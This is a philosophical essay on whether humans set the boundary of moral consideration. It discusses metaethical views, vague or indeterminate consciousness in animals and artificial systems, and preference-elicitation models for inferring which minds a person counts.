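Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard start from expressivism, the view that moral judgements are attitudes of approval and disapproval (Blackburn) or plans (Gibbard) rather than descriptions of moral facts. They are called quasi-realists because they try to recover nearly everything that realists ordinarily say. *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) describes how they do this. First, they read claims that sound like theory as further expressions of attitude. On this reading, someone who says "I could be wrong about octopuses" expresses approval of being willing to revise her attitude when she learns more. Second, they adopt minimalism about truth, on which saying "it is true that octopuses count" is just saying that octopuses count. A quasi-realist can therefore say that it is true that octopuses count and that people who deny it are mistaken.

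Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, philosophers of technology who write mostly about robots, doubt that moral status is a property a being has in itself. They point out that people rarely decide how to treat a being by first establishing what it can feel. More often, people learn what they owe others by living with them. On a relational account like this, an octopus that recognises its keeper in an aquarium may have a different moral standing from an octopus in a trawl net, although their nervous systems are alike. Coeckelbergh stresses that these relations grow out of language, technology and shared habits, so no single person can decide what they are. Gunkel borrows from Emmanuel Levinas, who held that people find themselves answerable to another's face before they know what the other is.

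### If everyone stopped caring about pigs

Enoch's third test, the one about discrimination, is to imagine that people's attitudes have changed and check whether a claim would still be true. Top hats are out of fashion, but they wouldn't be if everyone wore them and thought they were cool. Smoking would still cause cancer even if everyone believed it was harmless. If everyone stopped caring about pigs, a pig with a broken leg would still be in pain, and the question is whether its pain would still matter.

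A pig's pain would still matter to the pig if humans were indifferent to it. Street argues that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it is moved, without reflecting, to avoid it or make it stop. Some patients report after surgery or medication that they feel the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them. On Street's definition, that sensation is no longer a pain. She uses this definition against realists who cite pain as something bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. She argues that pain's badness for a creature depends on that creature's own attitude. In this case the attitude is the pig's, so human indifference could at most affect whether the pain gives humans a reason to do anything, as with the mouse in the trap.

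Enoch would say that it still gives them one, but a response-dependence theorist whose standard changes whenever people change has to say that it doesn't. Vallentyne imagines that a mutation, or something in the atmosphere, leads people to approve of torture for fun. If the standard follows what people feel at the time, this becomes permissible, which he thinks is crazy. It seems much more natural to say that the people have become depraved.

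Most people seem to agree with him. According to *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts*, people readily accept that brownies wouldn't be sweet if human taste were different, and that lions wouldn't be frightening if nobody were disposed to fear them. But they resist the idea that torturing people for pleasure might be fine if human moral feelings were different. Children similarly tend to think that a boy may wear a dress to school if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong even with the teacher's permission.

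Under Street's constructivism, whether people are mistaken to exclude an animal depends on their own values. People who stopped caring about pigs but still cared about dogs because dogs suffer would probably be mistaken by their own standards. If nothing in their remaining values supported caring about pigs, they would not be mistaken, and the pigs' pain would give them no reason to act.

Blackburn thinks a dog's pain would still matter if humans had different attitudes. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* quotes a 1981 passage in which he considers the sentence "If we had different attitudes it would not be wrong to kick dogs". He thinks anyone who says this is expressing the moral view that human reactions are what make it wrong to kick dogs, and he finds that view absurd. He thinks kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them. On Streumer's reading, someone who says that hurting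 pigs would still be wrong if nobody disapproved of it is expressing their own disapproval of hurting pigs in those circumstances.

*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* contains a good objection to this. A pastry-maker who wants sweet brownies adds sugar and leaves the customers' tongues alone, so by Blackburn's reasoning the sugar, not the tongue, makes brownies sweet. Yet sweetness does seem to depend on human taste, so Blackburn needs a further reason for treating wrongness differently. Robust realists have a more general suspicion that quasi-realists only mimic what realists say. Streumer replies that if moral sentences really do express these attitudes, quasi-realists mean what they say, though robust realists deny that the sentences express them.

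Relational accounts have the most trouble with this test. If a being has moral status only where people respond to it, a pig to which nobody responds has none, and a farmer could excuse his treatment of pigs by saying he had never related to them in any other way. A follower of Levinas might answer that a pig's face still calls for a response, and that people who feel nothing are failing to give one. But then something about the pig must explain why it calls for a response and a fence post doesn't. This brings the account closer to the theories that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel wanted to replace, which base moral status on a being's properties.

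### Fixing the standard by present attitudes

A theorist can base the standard on human responses and still say that the pigs' pain would go on mattering. Philosophers call the method rigidifying. The theorist uses people's actual attitudes to pick out a property, then holds on to the property when she imagines the attitudes changing. For pigs it works like this:

1. Observe which beings people actually care about, under whatever conditions the theory specifies.
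2. Find the property of those beings that produces the concern. Suppose it is the capacity to suffer.
3. Use "moral patient" for anything with that property, in every situation, real or imagined.
4. Imagine a world in which nobody cares about pigs. Pigs in that world can still suffer.
5. So they are moral patients in that world, and their pain matters.

A theorist who skipped step 3 and consulted the people in the imagined world would get the opposite answer.

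Vallentyne uses water as a comparison. People may identify water as the clear stuff that they drink and that flows in rivers, but that stuff is H₂O, and it would still be water if something else filled the rivers. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* takes another comparison, the word "oval", from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. People call a shape oval if it looks egg-shaped to them. If human vision changed so that eggs looked square, eggs would still be oval, because they would still have the shape the word refers to. A creature with different eyes could learn the geometry and sort ovals from other shapes without a mistake, though it might not see why anyone would want to. Likewise, someone without moral feelings could learn to sort moral patients from everything else.

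This approach handles imaginary worlds better than it handles the future. Suppose that each speaker's own society fixes the standard at the time of speaking. People today can then truly say that pigs will still count in 2100. But if people in 2100 have lost all concern for pigs, they can truly say that pigs don't count, because "moral patient" will refer to a different property when they use it, much as "here" refers to a different place when someone elsewhere says it. Vallentyne mentions that a theorist could avoid this by letting the first users of a moral word fix its meaning permanently. The boundary would then depend on people who may have cared about hardly anyone outside their own village.

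People may also be wrong about what their concern responds to now. *Moral Judgments, 2Dism, and Attitudinal Commitments* (2011) reproduces Tim Henning's summary of his theory that the actual world determines which objective properties moral words pick out, and that the words keep picking out those properties when speakers imagine other worlds. Suppose psychologists discovered that human concern for animals had only ever responded to soft fur and large eyes. On a simple theory of this kind, "moral patient" would have meant something soft and large-eyed all along. Most people would more likely conclude that they had been caring about the wrong thing. This is one reason theorists usually privilege some responses over others, such as those people would have after learning more, as Enoch notes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

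Vallentyne and Street draw opposite conclusions from this. Vallentyne says that a theory with a fixed standard is a form of objectivism, because the capacity to suffer doesn't depend on how anyone responds to it. Street says that such a theory isn't realist, because human attitudes selected that property and other creatures' attitudes could select another. They hardly disagree about how the method works, but Vallentyne focuses on the property and Street on how it was selected. Rigidifying the standard keeps pigs' moral status from changing with human feelings, but it gives no reason why present feelings should set the standard rather than others that people have had or might have.

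It also doesn't make the boundary any sharper. If people today are undecided about whether crabs count, step 2 doesn't yield a definite property, so a theorist who holds the result fixed still has an indefinite standard.

### Two communities

Street develops the charge of arbitrariness into an argument by imagining another community that also uses the word "good". Our attitudes tie the word to a natural property N, while theirs tie it to a different property, M. When we say that the good is N and they say that it is M, we are talking past each other, and each statement is true in its speaker's sense. No standard independent of both communities' attitudes determines whose sense is better, so neither community can properly accuse the other of a mistake.

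The same argument applies to minds. Suppose one community uses "moral patient" for whatever can suffer, and the other uses it for whatever can make and keep agreements. If an octopus can suffer but can't make and keep agreements, the first community says it is a moral patient, the second says it isn't, and both are right. A realist in Street's sense has to say that the two communities mean the same thing by "moral patient" and that at least one of them is wrong about octopuses.

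Saying that both communities are right sounds odd, and Streumer shows how a theorist could avoid it. The theorist can say that a claim's truth depends on the attitudes of whoever is assessing it. Members of each community will then call their own claim about the octopus true and the other community's false, without anyone having to call both true. But nobody has found a neutral assessor, so Street's main point still stands.

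*Good as usual* (Williamson, 2025) argues that values are much like other features of reality and that people can know about them in similar ways. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) reports Williamson's reply to Street that even if the two communities don't disagree, both may still be stating truths that are independent of minds. Whether an octopus can suffer doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. People determine only which property their word picks out, as they do with every word. Williamson adds that the communities could still disagree about whose distinction is more natural, meaning closer to a division that exists in the world anyway. Biologists might find, for instance, that the capacity to suffer marks a deep division among animals and the capacity to make agreements does not.

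Clarke-Doane accepts this reply but thinks the real problem is about what to do. His example is whether to kill one person to save five, but the same problem arises with an octopus. Suppose a member of each community is in a kitchen with a live octopus, and both know everything there is to know about it. They agree that it is a moral patient in the first community's sense and not in the second's, but the first person still wants to let it go and the second still wants to cook it. If the first says that they ought to let it go, the second can agree that this is true in the first community's sense of "ought" and add that, in his own community's sense, they ought to cook it. If the first insists that they ought to be guided by what they ought to do, the second can say the same using his own "ought".

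Clarke-Doane doesn't think naturalness helps, and he cites an example from Matti Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. Two communities apply the word "tasty" to different foods. One community's word happens to refer to a more fundamental property, because its members like foods that contain a certain chemical element. Eklund says this clearly wouldn't show that they had better taste. By the same reasoning, even if the capacity to suffer turned out to be a neater biological category than the capacity to make agreements, that alone wouldn't make it the better thing to care about.

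A realist can object that a person who knows what she ought to do has no further question about what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what it means for her knowledge to settle the question. If the claim that it does is one more factual claim, the other community can make a parallel claim about its own "ought". If it expresses a practical commitment, then the commitment settles the question, rather than her knowledge. He concludes that only expressivists like Blackburn and Gibbard escape the problem, provided they explain thoughts about what one ought to do in terms of decisions about what to do.

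Clarke-Doane may well be right that people need some commitment as well as knowledge before they act. But his argument applies to every theory on which moral judgements state facts, including Enoch's. As Loeb noticed, people would have to decide whether to be guided by moral facts even if there were some, so having to decide is no evidence that they drew the boundary. He also suggests that people may not need moral facts to settle what to do. A man who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that he can help, but he doesn't also need to know that helping would be good. Similarly, a cook who already cares whether she hurts animals may need to know only whether boiling water hurts a crab.

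### What is left to discover

If humans set the boundary, there may still be something to discover about where it lies. A response-dependence theorist has to find out what octopuses are like and how people would respond if they learned this. A constructivist like Street also has to find out how a person's values fit together, which that person can be wrong about for her whole life. On both accounts, people discover where the boundary lies relative to human attitudes, and on Street's it may differ from person to person.

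Quasi-realists don't fit this description, because they deny that the octopus's pain matters only relative to someone. They can speak of discovering that octopuses count and explain the discovery by pointing to what hurts an octopus. They reject only the idea of a further moral reality, outside all moral thinking, for the discovery to match.

"Nothing to discover" comes closest to being true on a relational account in which a being's status comes from how people treat it. A society that began to treat octopuses as companions would change their status, though historians could still discover what it had been before. The phrase may also be true of particular minds on Street's view. If someone worked through their values carefully and still found that those values didn't settle the status of a strange mind like the one in *Against asking if AIs are conscious*, a constructivist should agree with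 AlexMennen that there was nothing for that person to discover. Most people's values already cover injuries and preferences like those of an octopus, so gaps of this kind seem likelier for artificial systems.

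## Borderline cases and rival meanings of consciousness

Even if everyone agreed that moral patients are the beings that can have felt experiences, the boundary of moral consideration would be only as definite as the boundary of phenomenal consciousness, and several philosophers doubt that consciousness has a definite boundary. It might fade out gradually among the simpler animals, with no sharp cutoff. Or the word "conscious" might fit two properties equally well, only one of which an octopus has. Both possibilities arise even if moral realism is true, because they concern what consciousness is and what the word refers to.

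### From a fertilised egg to an adult

A fertilised human egg is a single cell, and hardly anyone thinks it can feel anything. An eighteen-year-old can. Between fertilisation and an eighteenth birthday there are about 590 million seconds, and very little changes in any one of them. Philosophers use series like this to build what they call a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap:

1. One second after fertilisation, the egg can't have conscious experiences.
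2. If a developing human can't have conscious experiences at one second, it still can't a second later.
3. So, after about 590 million applications of step 2, an eighteen-year-old can't have conscious experiences.

The conclusion is false and step 1 seems true, so the mistake is probably in step 2. But rejecting step 2 seems to mean that a fetus can't feel anything at one second and can at the next. People who find this incredible usually say that "can have conscious experiences" is vague. One common way to make sense of vagueness is to consider every reasonable way of making a word precise. "Tall" could reasonably mean over 1.80 metres or over 1.85 metres, but not over 1.20 metres. A claim is true if it holds on all the reasonable versions, false if it holds on none, and indeterminate if it holds on only some. It is then true that the eighteen-year-old can have experiences, false that the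 egg can, and indeterminate whether a fetus can at some stage in between.

Other philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If so, there is an exact second at which a fetus becomes able to feel, just as there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall. The boundary of moral consideration could then be well defined, but this wouldn't help anyone deciding whom to protect.

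People often confuse being a borderline case of a property with having only a little of it. A feather has far less mass than a truck, but it isn't a borderline case of having mass. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, uses mass to argue that if consciousness comes in degrees, a being with any positive degree of it is plausibly simply conscious. A patient going under an anaesthetic may hear only a vague murmur of voices, but as Carruthers notes in *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), it is still definitely like something to hear it. A property can also have borderline cases even though its ordinary cases don't differ in degree. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, suggests that cars, buses and bicycles are all equally vehicles, while a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle.

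Someone who thinks a crab is slightly conscious has put it inside the boundary, perhaps with very little weight, as Tomasik does with electrons, while someone who thinks it is a borderline case hasn't put it on either side. *Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness*, the abstract of a 2018 talk, contains a model that gives borderline cases part of the weight. If a state met the condition for being conscious to degree 0.4, and would have had a badness of 10 as a clear case of conscious pain, its badness would be 0.4 × 10 = 4. But a man with thinning hair isn't exactly 0.4 bald, and borderline states of consciousness probably don't have exact numbers either. It is also hard to say how bad such a state would have been as a clear case.

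### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Schwitzgebel argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, an exact line separates conscious beings from the rest, or some beings are borderline cases. He finds the first two hard to believe. Even people who think electrons are conscious usually have to say which combinations of particles form another conscious being. If every combination did, each particle in a person's body would belong to so many conscious beings that the number would have about 10⁷⁹ digits.

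The leading scientific theories make an exact line look unlikely. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when the brain makes its content widely available to systems for memory, speech and planning. Other theorists tie consciousness to flexible kinds of learning. Both availability and flexibility come in degrees, and neither kind of theory gives a reason to put the threshold at one exact point.

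Consciousness might appear suddenly during a gradual change, as ice does when water cools steadily. Schwitzgebel replies that freezing changes many things at about the same time. Ice can support a coin, for example, and be cut into blocks. Researchers have found no comparable moment in fetal development and no comparable gap between one group of animals and the next. If consciousness appeared suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, it would make almost no difference to anything and would be very hard to detect. Even water takes a moment to freeze, so the comparison doesn't support a perfectly sharp line.

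Perhaps the sudden change from no consciousness to some is very small. A woman with one penny can buy no more than a woman with nothing, but she definitely has some money. Some animal might likewise have a tiny amount of consciousness, but it is hard to say which. A lizard's eyes take in a lot of detail, so if it has any visual experience, it would be odd for that experience to be a single grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. Anyone who keeps looking for something simple enough will end up with something like a thermostat, and will be close to saying that everything is conscious.

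Whether human consciousness has a sharp boundary is partly an empirical question. Carruthers thinks it does, because activity in a human brain either reaches the threshold for broadcasting to the whole workspace or falls short of it. Schwitzgebel accepts that such jumps are common, but he cites studies in which responses and brain activity sometimes fell between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns. People usually see a picture consciously if it stays on a screen for 200 milliseconds before another image covers it, and usually don't if it stays for 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether they saw anything. Some of these states may be borderline cases of consciousness, although the people themselves are clearly conscious throughout.

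The main argument against borderline consciousness is that nobody can imagine it. On this view, a snail either feels something or feels nothing, because half a feeling would already be a feeling. Schwitzgebel reports a careful version by the philosopher Michael Antony, who says that to be competent with a vague concept, a person must be able to conceive of a series that runs from clear non-cases through borderline cases to clear cases. For baldness, she can imagine men with fewer and fewer hairs. For consciousness, no property seems to provide such a series. Having a point of view already implies being conscious. The number of connections in a brain doesn't work either, because people who believe in immaterial minds also have the concept of consciousness, and having it doesn't require them to think that consciousness depends on brain connections.

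In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon holds that every borderline case must have a description that would show any sufficiently competent speaker what makes it borderline. He thinks no physical description of a creature could show this about consciousness, because people can conceive of zombies, creatures physically identical to humans but without experiences. Someone who had read a complete physical description of a snail could still wonder whether the snail definitely felt something or definitely didn't.

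Schwitzgebel answers that people who try to imagine borderline consciousness from the inside are attempting the impossible, because they want to know what it is definitely like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. This is like searching for borderline bald men through a filter that lets only clearly bald men through, and then concluding that there are no borderline cases. He also thinks people may not fully grasp their own concept of consciousness. Someone in 1500 might have thought that lead shades gradually into gold and that a sharp line separates living from lifeless things, but the reverse turned out to be closer to the truth. Antony allows that the concept of consciousness might change in a similar way as people learn more, so the two may not disagree much.

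This reply seems good enough for someone who already thinks consciousness is physical. But as Schwitzgebel acknowledges, someone who is surer that consciousness is sharp than that it is physical can reverse the argument and conclude that the physical theories are wrong.

Michael Tye used to think that consciousness has borderline cases, according to Schwitzgebel's post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he argues that consciousness can't have borderline cases, although physical states such as brain activity always allow them. To reconcile these claims, he supposes that every elementary particle has a simple, contentless kind of experience, which he writes as consciousness*. A larger whole inherits this experience only when its particles form a representation that is ready to guide action, as they do in a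 human brain but not in a rock.

A reviewer of Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that being "ready to guide action" is itself vague, as Tye admits, so it seems arbitrary that some borderline arrangements of particles should pass consciousness\* on and others shouldn't. The reviewer suspects that people think consciousness can't have borderline cases because they still half believe it is non-physical. Many people in the nineteenth century thought the same about life, because a thing either had a vital force or lacked one. Biologists no longer believe in vital forces and accept viruses as borderline cases. Tye answers that people can accept that there was never any vital force, but it would be absurd to learn that there had never been any experience. The reviewer replies that people could give up their mistaken idea of what experience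 is without denying that it exists.

If consciousness has borderline cases, they may include few animals. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, calls this kind of indeterminacy mild. Some extinct ancestor of the mammals probably had a borderline neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that many researchers link to human experience, but every living mammal definitely has one. Schwitzgebel is less confident and says the grey area might stretch from jellyfish to lizards. People could also build artificial systems that fall inside it. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that engineers could build a system that makes information available to some of its parts but not others.

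### Two properties in one brain

David Papineau, a philosopher who thinks consciousness is physical, describes a different way it could lack a boundary. Schwitzgebel quotes his example of an Inuit word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything that looked and worked that way, but not if it meant oil from whales. Every earlier sample had fitted both meanings, so people's use of the word had probably favoured neither. The new product clearly fitted one meaning and clearly didn't fit the other, so it wasn't a borderline case in the way that a man with thinning hair is.

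Papineau thinks that "conscious" is like the word for whale oil, and Birch develops the idea. Birch describes two properties that "conscious" might refer to, which he calls F and N. F is a functional property, defined by what it does, such as making information available throughout the brain. N is the mechanism that does this in humans, perhaps a pattern of activity among certain neurons in the neocortex. N is related to F roughly as a pendulum and gears are to keeping time. Birch assumes, perhaps optimistically, that scientists will one day agree on exactly what F and N are. The problem he has in mind would remain even then.

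In humans, F and N always occur together. They probably come apart in other animals. The neocortex evolved after the ancestors of mammals had separated from those of birds and reptiles, so N is unlikely to exist outside mammals. F could have evolved several times with different machinery. Birch quotes the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who wouldn't be surprised to find the same sort of workspace in all mammals and in many birds and fish. A machine could have F too. If Birch is right about what "conscious" refers to, the five minds come out as follows:

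| | Has N? | Has F? | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human adult** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Mouse** | probably | probably | probably |
| **Octopus** | almost certainly not | perhaps | indeterminate if it has F, otherwise no |
| **Crab** | almost certainly not | perhaps | indeterminate if it has F, otherwise no |
| **Artificial system** | no | perhaps | indeterminate if it has F, otherwise no |

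Birch's argument applies to a popular view called type-B materialism. Type-B materialists think that consciousness is a physical property but that the concept of consciousness doesn't reveal which one. They therefore have to explain how the concept refers to any physical property at all. People's beliefs often help determine what a word refers to. The word "platypus" refers to platypuses partly because people correctly believe that platypuses are egg-laying mammals. But many common beliefs about consciousness, for example that it isn't physical or that each person knows its whole nature from the inside, are false if materialism is true. Experts can't help much either. Someone who knows little about arthritis can let doctors settle what the word means, but someone who looks up consciousness in a textbook will just find an instruction to attend to their own experiences.

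That leaves the way people apply the concept to themselves. A woman counts her view of a blue sky as conscious and the digestion of her breakfast as unconscious. The states she counts as conscious are exactly the states that have F, and also exactly the states that have N, so her use of the concept fits both properties perfectly.

To get from here to moral consideration, Birch uses three premises. In shortened form, the argument is:

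1. If a being's interests register in conscious experience, for instance as pain, they deserve higher moral priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious.
2. For many animals other than mammals, whether their interests register in conscious experience depends on whether their good and bad states are phenomenally conscious.
3. The concept of phenomenal consciousness refers indeterminately to N, which these animals lack, and to F, which many of them have.
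4. So for many of these animals, it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

Octopuses show why the second premise is plausible. In an experiment by Robyn Crook that Birch describes, octopuses groomed the place where she had injected them with acetic acid, and they stopped when she gave them a local anaesthetic. They later avoided the chamber where they had received the injection and preferred one where they had received the anaesthetic. This is good evidence that the injury was bad for them in some sense. It doesn't establish whether they felt the injury, and if the third premise is true, that question may have no answer.

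Birch deliberately keeps the first premise cautious. He doesn't say that beings without consciousness have no moral status, so his conclusion is about how much priority an octopus deserves. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings are moral patients must draw the stronger conclusion that it is indeterminate whether an octopus is inside the boundary at all. Birch calls the indeterminacy radical because it could apply to any bird, fish or octopus that has F. He finds something troubling in every rule he considers for acting despite it.

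Birch's premises are all compatible with Enoch's robust realism, but a realist could reply that the moral facts might concern F or N directly. If pain matters because of F, then an octopus's pain matters as long as the octopus has F, whatever "conscious" refers to. The boundary would be definite, and only the usual way of describing it would be indeterminate. But nobody seems to have a way to find out whether F or N is what matters, since people's best evidence that pain matters comes from their own pains, which always have both.

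### That sort of neighbourhood

Carruthers, who is also a materialist, doesn't think there is a fact about consciousness in animals either, but he has different properties in mind. A monkey may have a global workspace of some kind without having one organised like a human's. He thinks the way people use the concept of consciousness doesn't settle how similar the two workspaces must be for the monkey to be conscious. People could pick a degree of similarity, but this would be "a stipulation, not a discovery".

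Birch explains the difficulty with an analogy in *The Positive Semantic Argument*. A woman moving to a new city visits a neighbourhood and exclaims that this is the sort of neighbourhood where her family should live, though she couldn't say exactly what sort she means. Birch supposes that the places to which such a person applies the phrase are all fairly prosperous and have few guns. In another country, some neighbourhoods are prosperous and full of guns. Someone could take her to one and ask whether it is "that sort of neighbourhood". Even if nobody does, there may be a fact about what she would say, just as there may be a fact about whether Anna would like durian. Her dispositions could then settle what the phrase means.

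People learn the concept of consciousness by attending to their own experiences and thinking of them as "this sort of thing". To find out whether the concept covers a monkey's mental state, a person would have to experience that state from the inside and judge whether it was the same sort of thing. But the person could only judge this by reflecting on the state, and Carruthers thinks that monkeys can't reflect on their own states in this way. A mind with the monkey's perceptions and a person's ability to reflect would no longer be the monkey's mind. So there is no fact about how the person would judge the monkey's state as it actually is, and Carruthers concludes that there is no fact about whether that state is conscious.

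Carruthers draws the same conclusion about human infants and some adults with brain damage. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the argument, since they are more certain that babies feel pain than of any theory of how words refer. Commenting on the earlier post, Eric Thomson objected that there could be a fact about a cat's experiences even if nobody could judge them from the inside. He thought Carruthers must be assuming that whatever people can't check isn't a fact. Carruthers replied that Thomson was assuming that experience is something beyond what an outside observer could describe. In Carruthers's view, someone who knew everything about how a salmon's mind works and how it resembles a human one would know all there is to know about it.

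*Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* raises another objection to Carruthers. Ordinary people think that consciousness is all-or-nothing and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers treats the first idea as one scientists could never overturn, but he is willing to give up the second. If he allowed that consciousness might come in degrees, he could say that a monkey has a good deal of it. He also seems to dismiss too quickly the possibility that humans and some animals share a core broadcasting mechanism that is definitely present or absent.

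Nicholas Shea has a more general reply, which Birch discusses at length. Shea thinks a concept refers to whatever property explains why people's predictions succeed when they use it. Suppose the woman predicts that someone will soon pick up the litter because this is "that sort of neighbourhood", and her predictions of this kind are usually right. If prosperity explains her success and the scarcity of guns doesn't, she is talking about prosperous neighbourhoods, even if she has never thought about money.

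People also make predictions about consciousness. Someone who consciously sees a face is likely to remember it later, while someone who takes it in unconsciously is very unlikely to remember seeing it. Birch doubts that either F or N explains this better than the other, because the two are so closely related. A psychologist can explain the memory by how F connects to the systems for remembering, and a neuroscientist can explain it by how N connects to the neurons that store memories. Both explanations are correct, and they complement each other.

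Predictions about octopuses don't break the tie. Suppose people predicted that an octopus would remember whatever it consciously saw, and it did. N couldn't explain that success, because the octopus doesn't have N. But the prediction succeeded only if the octopus consciously saw something. Observers can check what it remembers, but they can't say that it consciously saw anything without assuming that "conscious" refers to F. Birch thinks Shea's idea may work better against Carruthers, since a detailed description of the human workspace might include features that play no part in explaining memory. The meaning of "conscious" could then exclude those features, and more animals might qualify.

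Schwitzgebel is more optimistic about the concept itself. He thinks that a felt pinch, a view of a room and a thought at the front of someone's mind obviously have a property in common, and that "conscious" refers to that property, whatever its physical basis is. Birch could reply that this leaves open whether the obvious property is F or N. But if Schwitzgebel is right that there is only one such property, then there is a fact about which it is, even if people can't tell.

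### Keeping or replacing the criterion

The problem about F and N doesn't arise in the same way for dualists, who think that experience is non-physical. If there is a special property that matches people's ordinary beliefs about consciousness, then "conscious" refers to that property, and an octopus either has it or doesn't. The same goes for Russellian monists, who think that the basic physical things have an inner nature from which experience comes. Birch points out that these philosophers instead have to explain how such a property fits into the scientific picture of the world and how anyone could find out which animals have it. Dualism would make the boundary more likely to be definite but might make it harder to find.

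According to Birch, Ned Block assumes that there is a fact about whether consciousness is F or N but argues that people can't know it. If he is right, whether an octopus has experiences may be a fact that people can't know, like Caesar's weight on the day he died. The difficulty for this view is explaining what makes the word "consciousness" refer to one property when people's use of it fits both. One suggestion is that words tend to refer to the most natural property that roughly fits their use, as "gold" referred to a chemical element long before anyone knew about protons. But F and N may both be natural enough, since psychologists have good reasons to group minds by F and neuroscientists have good reasons to group brains by N.

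Gough argues in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status* that moral status partly determines which beings are phenomenally conscious. If octopuses have moral status, this could be part of what makes it true that they are conscious. But people who accept this can't rely on consciousness alone to find out whether octopuses have moral status. If humans decide which animals have moral status, they would also partly decide which animals are conscious. That seems much harder to believe than that humans set a moral boundary.

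In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that moral status can't depend on consciousness and recommends giving up that criterion. He assumes that the mind is material, and he agrees with Birch and Carruthers that it is then often indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. He also thinks people can't be satisfied with an account that leaves moral status indeterminate. This won't persuade someone who thinks the boundary may be indefinite, and Kammerer accepts that a full defence of his assumption would take more argument.

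Kammerer's other argument doesn't depend on indeterminacy. People feel certain that pain is bad because they can tell just by attending to it. But when they attend to pain, it also seems to be more than a physical process. If materialism is true, introspection is wrong about that, so Kammerer thinks people should trust it less as evidence that pain is bad. Even if scientists found a property that every conscious human state had and that every animal definitely had or lacked, people would still need a reason to think it mattered.

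Kammerer's argument seems to prove less than he wants. A man with a burnt hand may be wrong about what his pain consists of and still be right that it is awful. Kammerer allows that introspection might be reliable about value but not about other things, though he thinks that anyone who says so now has to give a reason. Even then, the belief that pain is bad would be about as certain as other moral beliefs, which is certain enough for most people to act on.

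Kammerer would look at what animals want. An octopus with an injured arm wants the pain to stop, and leaving that desire unsatisfied is bad for the octopus. Researchers can define desire by what it does, so they don't need introspection to define the word, and they don't have to settle whether F or N is consciousness. He thinks there is then a fact about whether a given creature has desires, even if it is hard to discover. But a functional definition doesn't obviously settle how simple a creature can be and still want something. On some views, even bacteria value some conditions over others in a very basic way. Replacing consciousness with desire may therefore remove the rivalry between F and N but leave another sorites series, from bacteria to people.

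Kammerer warns against looking for another single property that divides all creatures into two classes. He describes a scale with many dimensions, which runs from the simplest kinds of valuing to the kind found in people who care about something and also want to go on caring about it. He thinks desires further up this scale matter more. On his approach, the exact location of the boundary would matter less, because creatures near it would have very little moral weight.

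Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, thinks people should stop expecting to discover which beings are conscious. Anthis (2018) points out in *What is sentience?* that a programmer could write a program to sort whole numbers into even and odd, but not one to sort everything in the universe into conscious and unconscious, because the usual definitions are too imprecise. Asking whether an insect is conscious is like asking whether San Francisco's 282-metre Mount Davidson is really a mountain. People have to define "conscious" or "mountain" more precisely before either question has an answer.

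This is a good argument about doubtful cases, but an imprecise word can still have clear ones. Mount Everest is a mountain on any reasonable definition, and a human adult is likewise conscious whether the word refers to F or to N. Anthis doubts that the usual definitions settle even this for anyone except the person using them, but "mountain" also has clear cases without a precise definition. For insects, Anthis proposes that people find out what features insects have and then ask which of those they care about. Someone who learned that an insect could be anxious and could learn from reward and punishment might decide to care about it.

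## Asking people which minds count

Anthis's advice about insects depends on asking people which features they care about. Researchers in marketing, medicine and computer science already ask similar questions about other things, using a method called preference elicitation. They collect people's choices or ratings and infer a rule that covers further cases. If someone could infer such a rule for minds, the boundary of moral consideration might be as definite as the voting age, even though humans had set it.

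### From answers to a rule

Suppose a researcher wants to know which minds Anna counts. The researcher could proceed like this:

1. Choose some features and give each mind a number for each of them, such as 1 if it protects an injury and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Show Anna pairs of minds and ask which it would be worse to harm, or ask her to rate minds one at a time.
3. Find the weight for each feature that best fits her answers.
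4. Set a threshold, so that a mind counts if its weighted total is higher.
5. Apply the rule to minds that Anna has never considered.

The simplest rules add things up. If x₁ to xₙ are a mind's numbers and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, the mind's score is:

> s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard assumption that a person prefers whichever option scores higher. The features that determine the score can include anything she cares about, such as past misbehaviour, so the assumption doesn't make her a utilitarian.

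Anna will sometimes contradict herself, so researchers often use a model that gives only the probability of each answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that she picks mind A over mind B is:

> P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If the scores are equal, Anna picks each mind half the time. If A's score is one point higher, she picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is three points higher, about 95%. The researcher looks for the weights that make her actual answers most probable.

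Comparisons can't determine the threshold in step 4, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave all the probabilities the same. If Anna says that harming a crab would be worse than harming a sponge, she may think that both count or that neither does. To place the threshold, the researcher has to ask her directly whether particular minds count.

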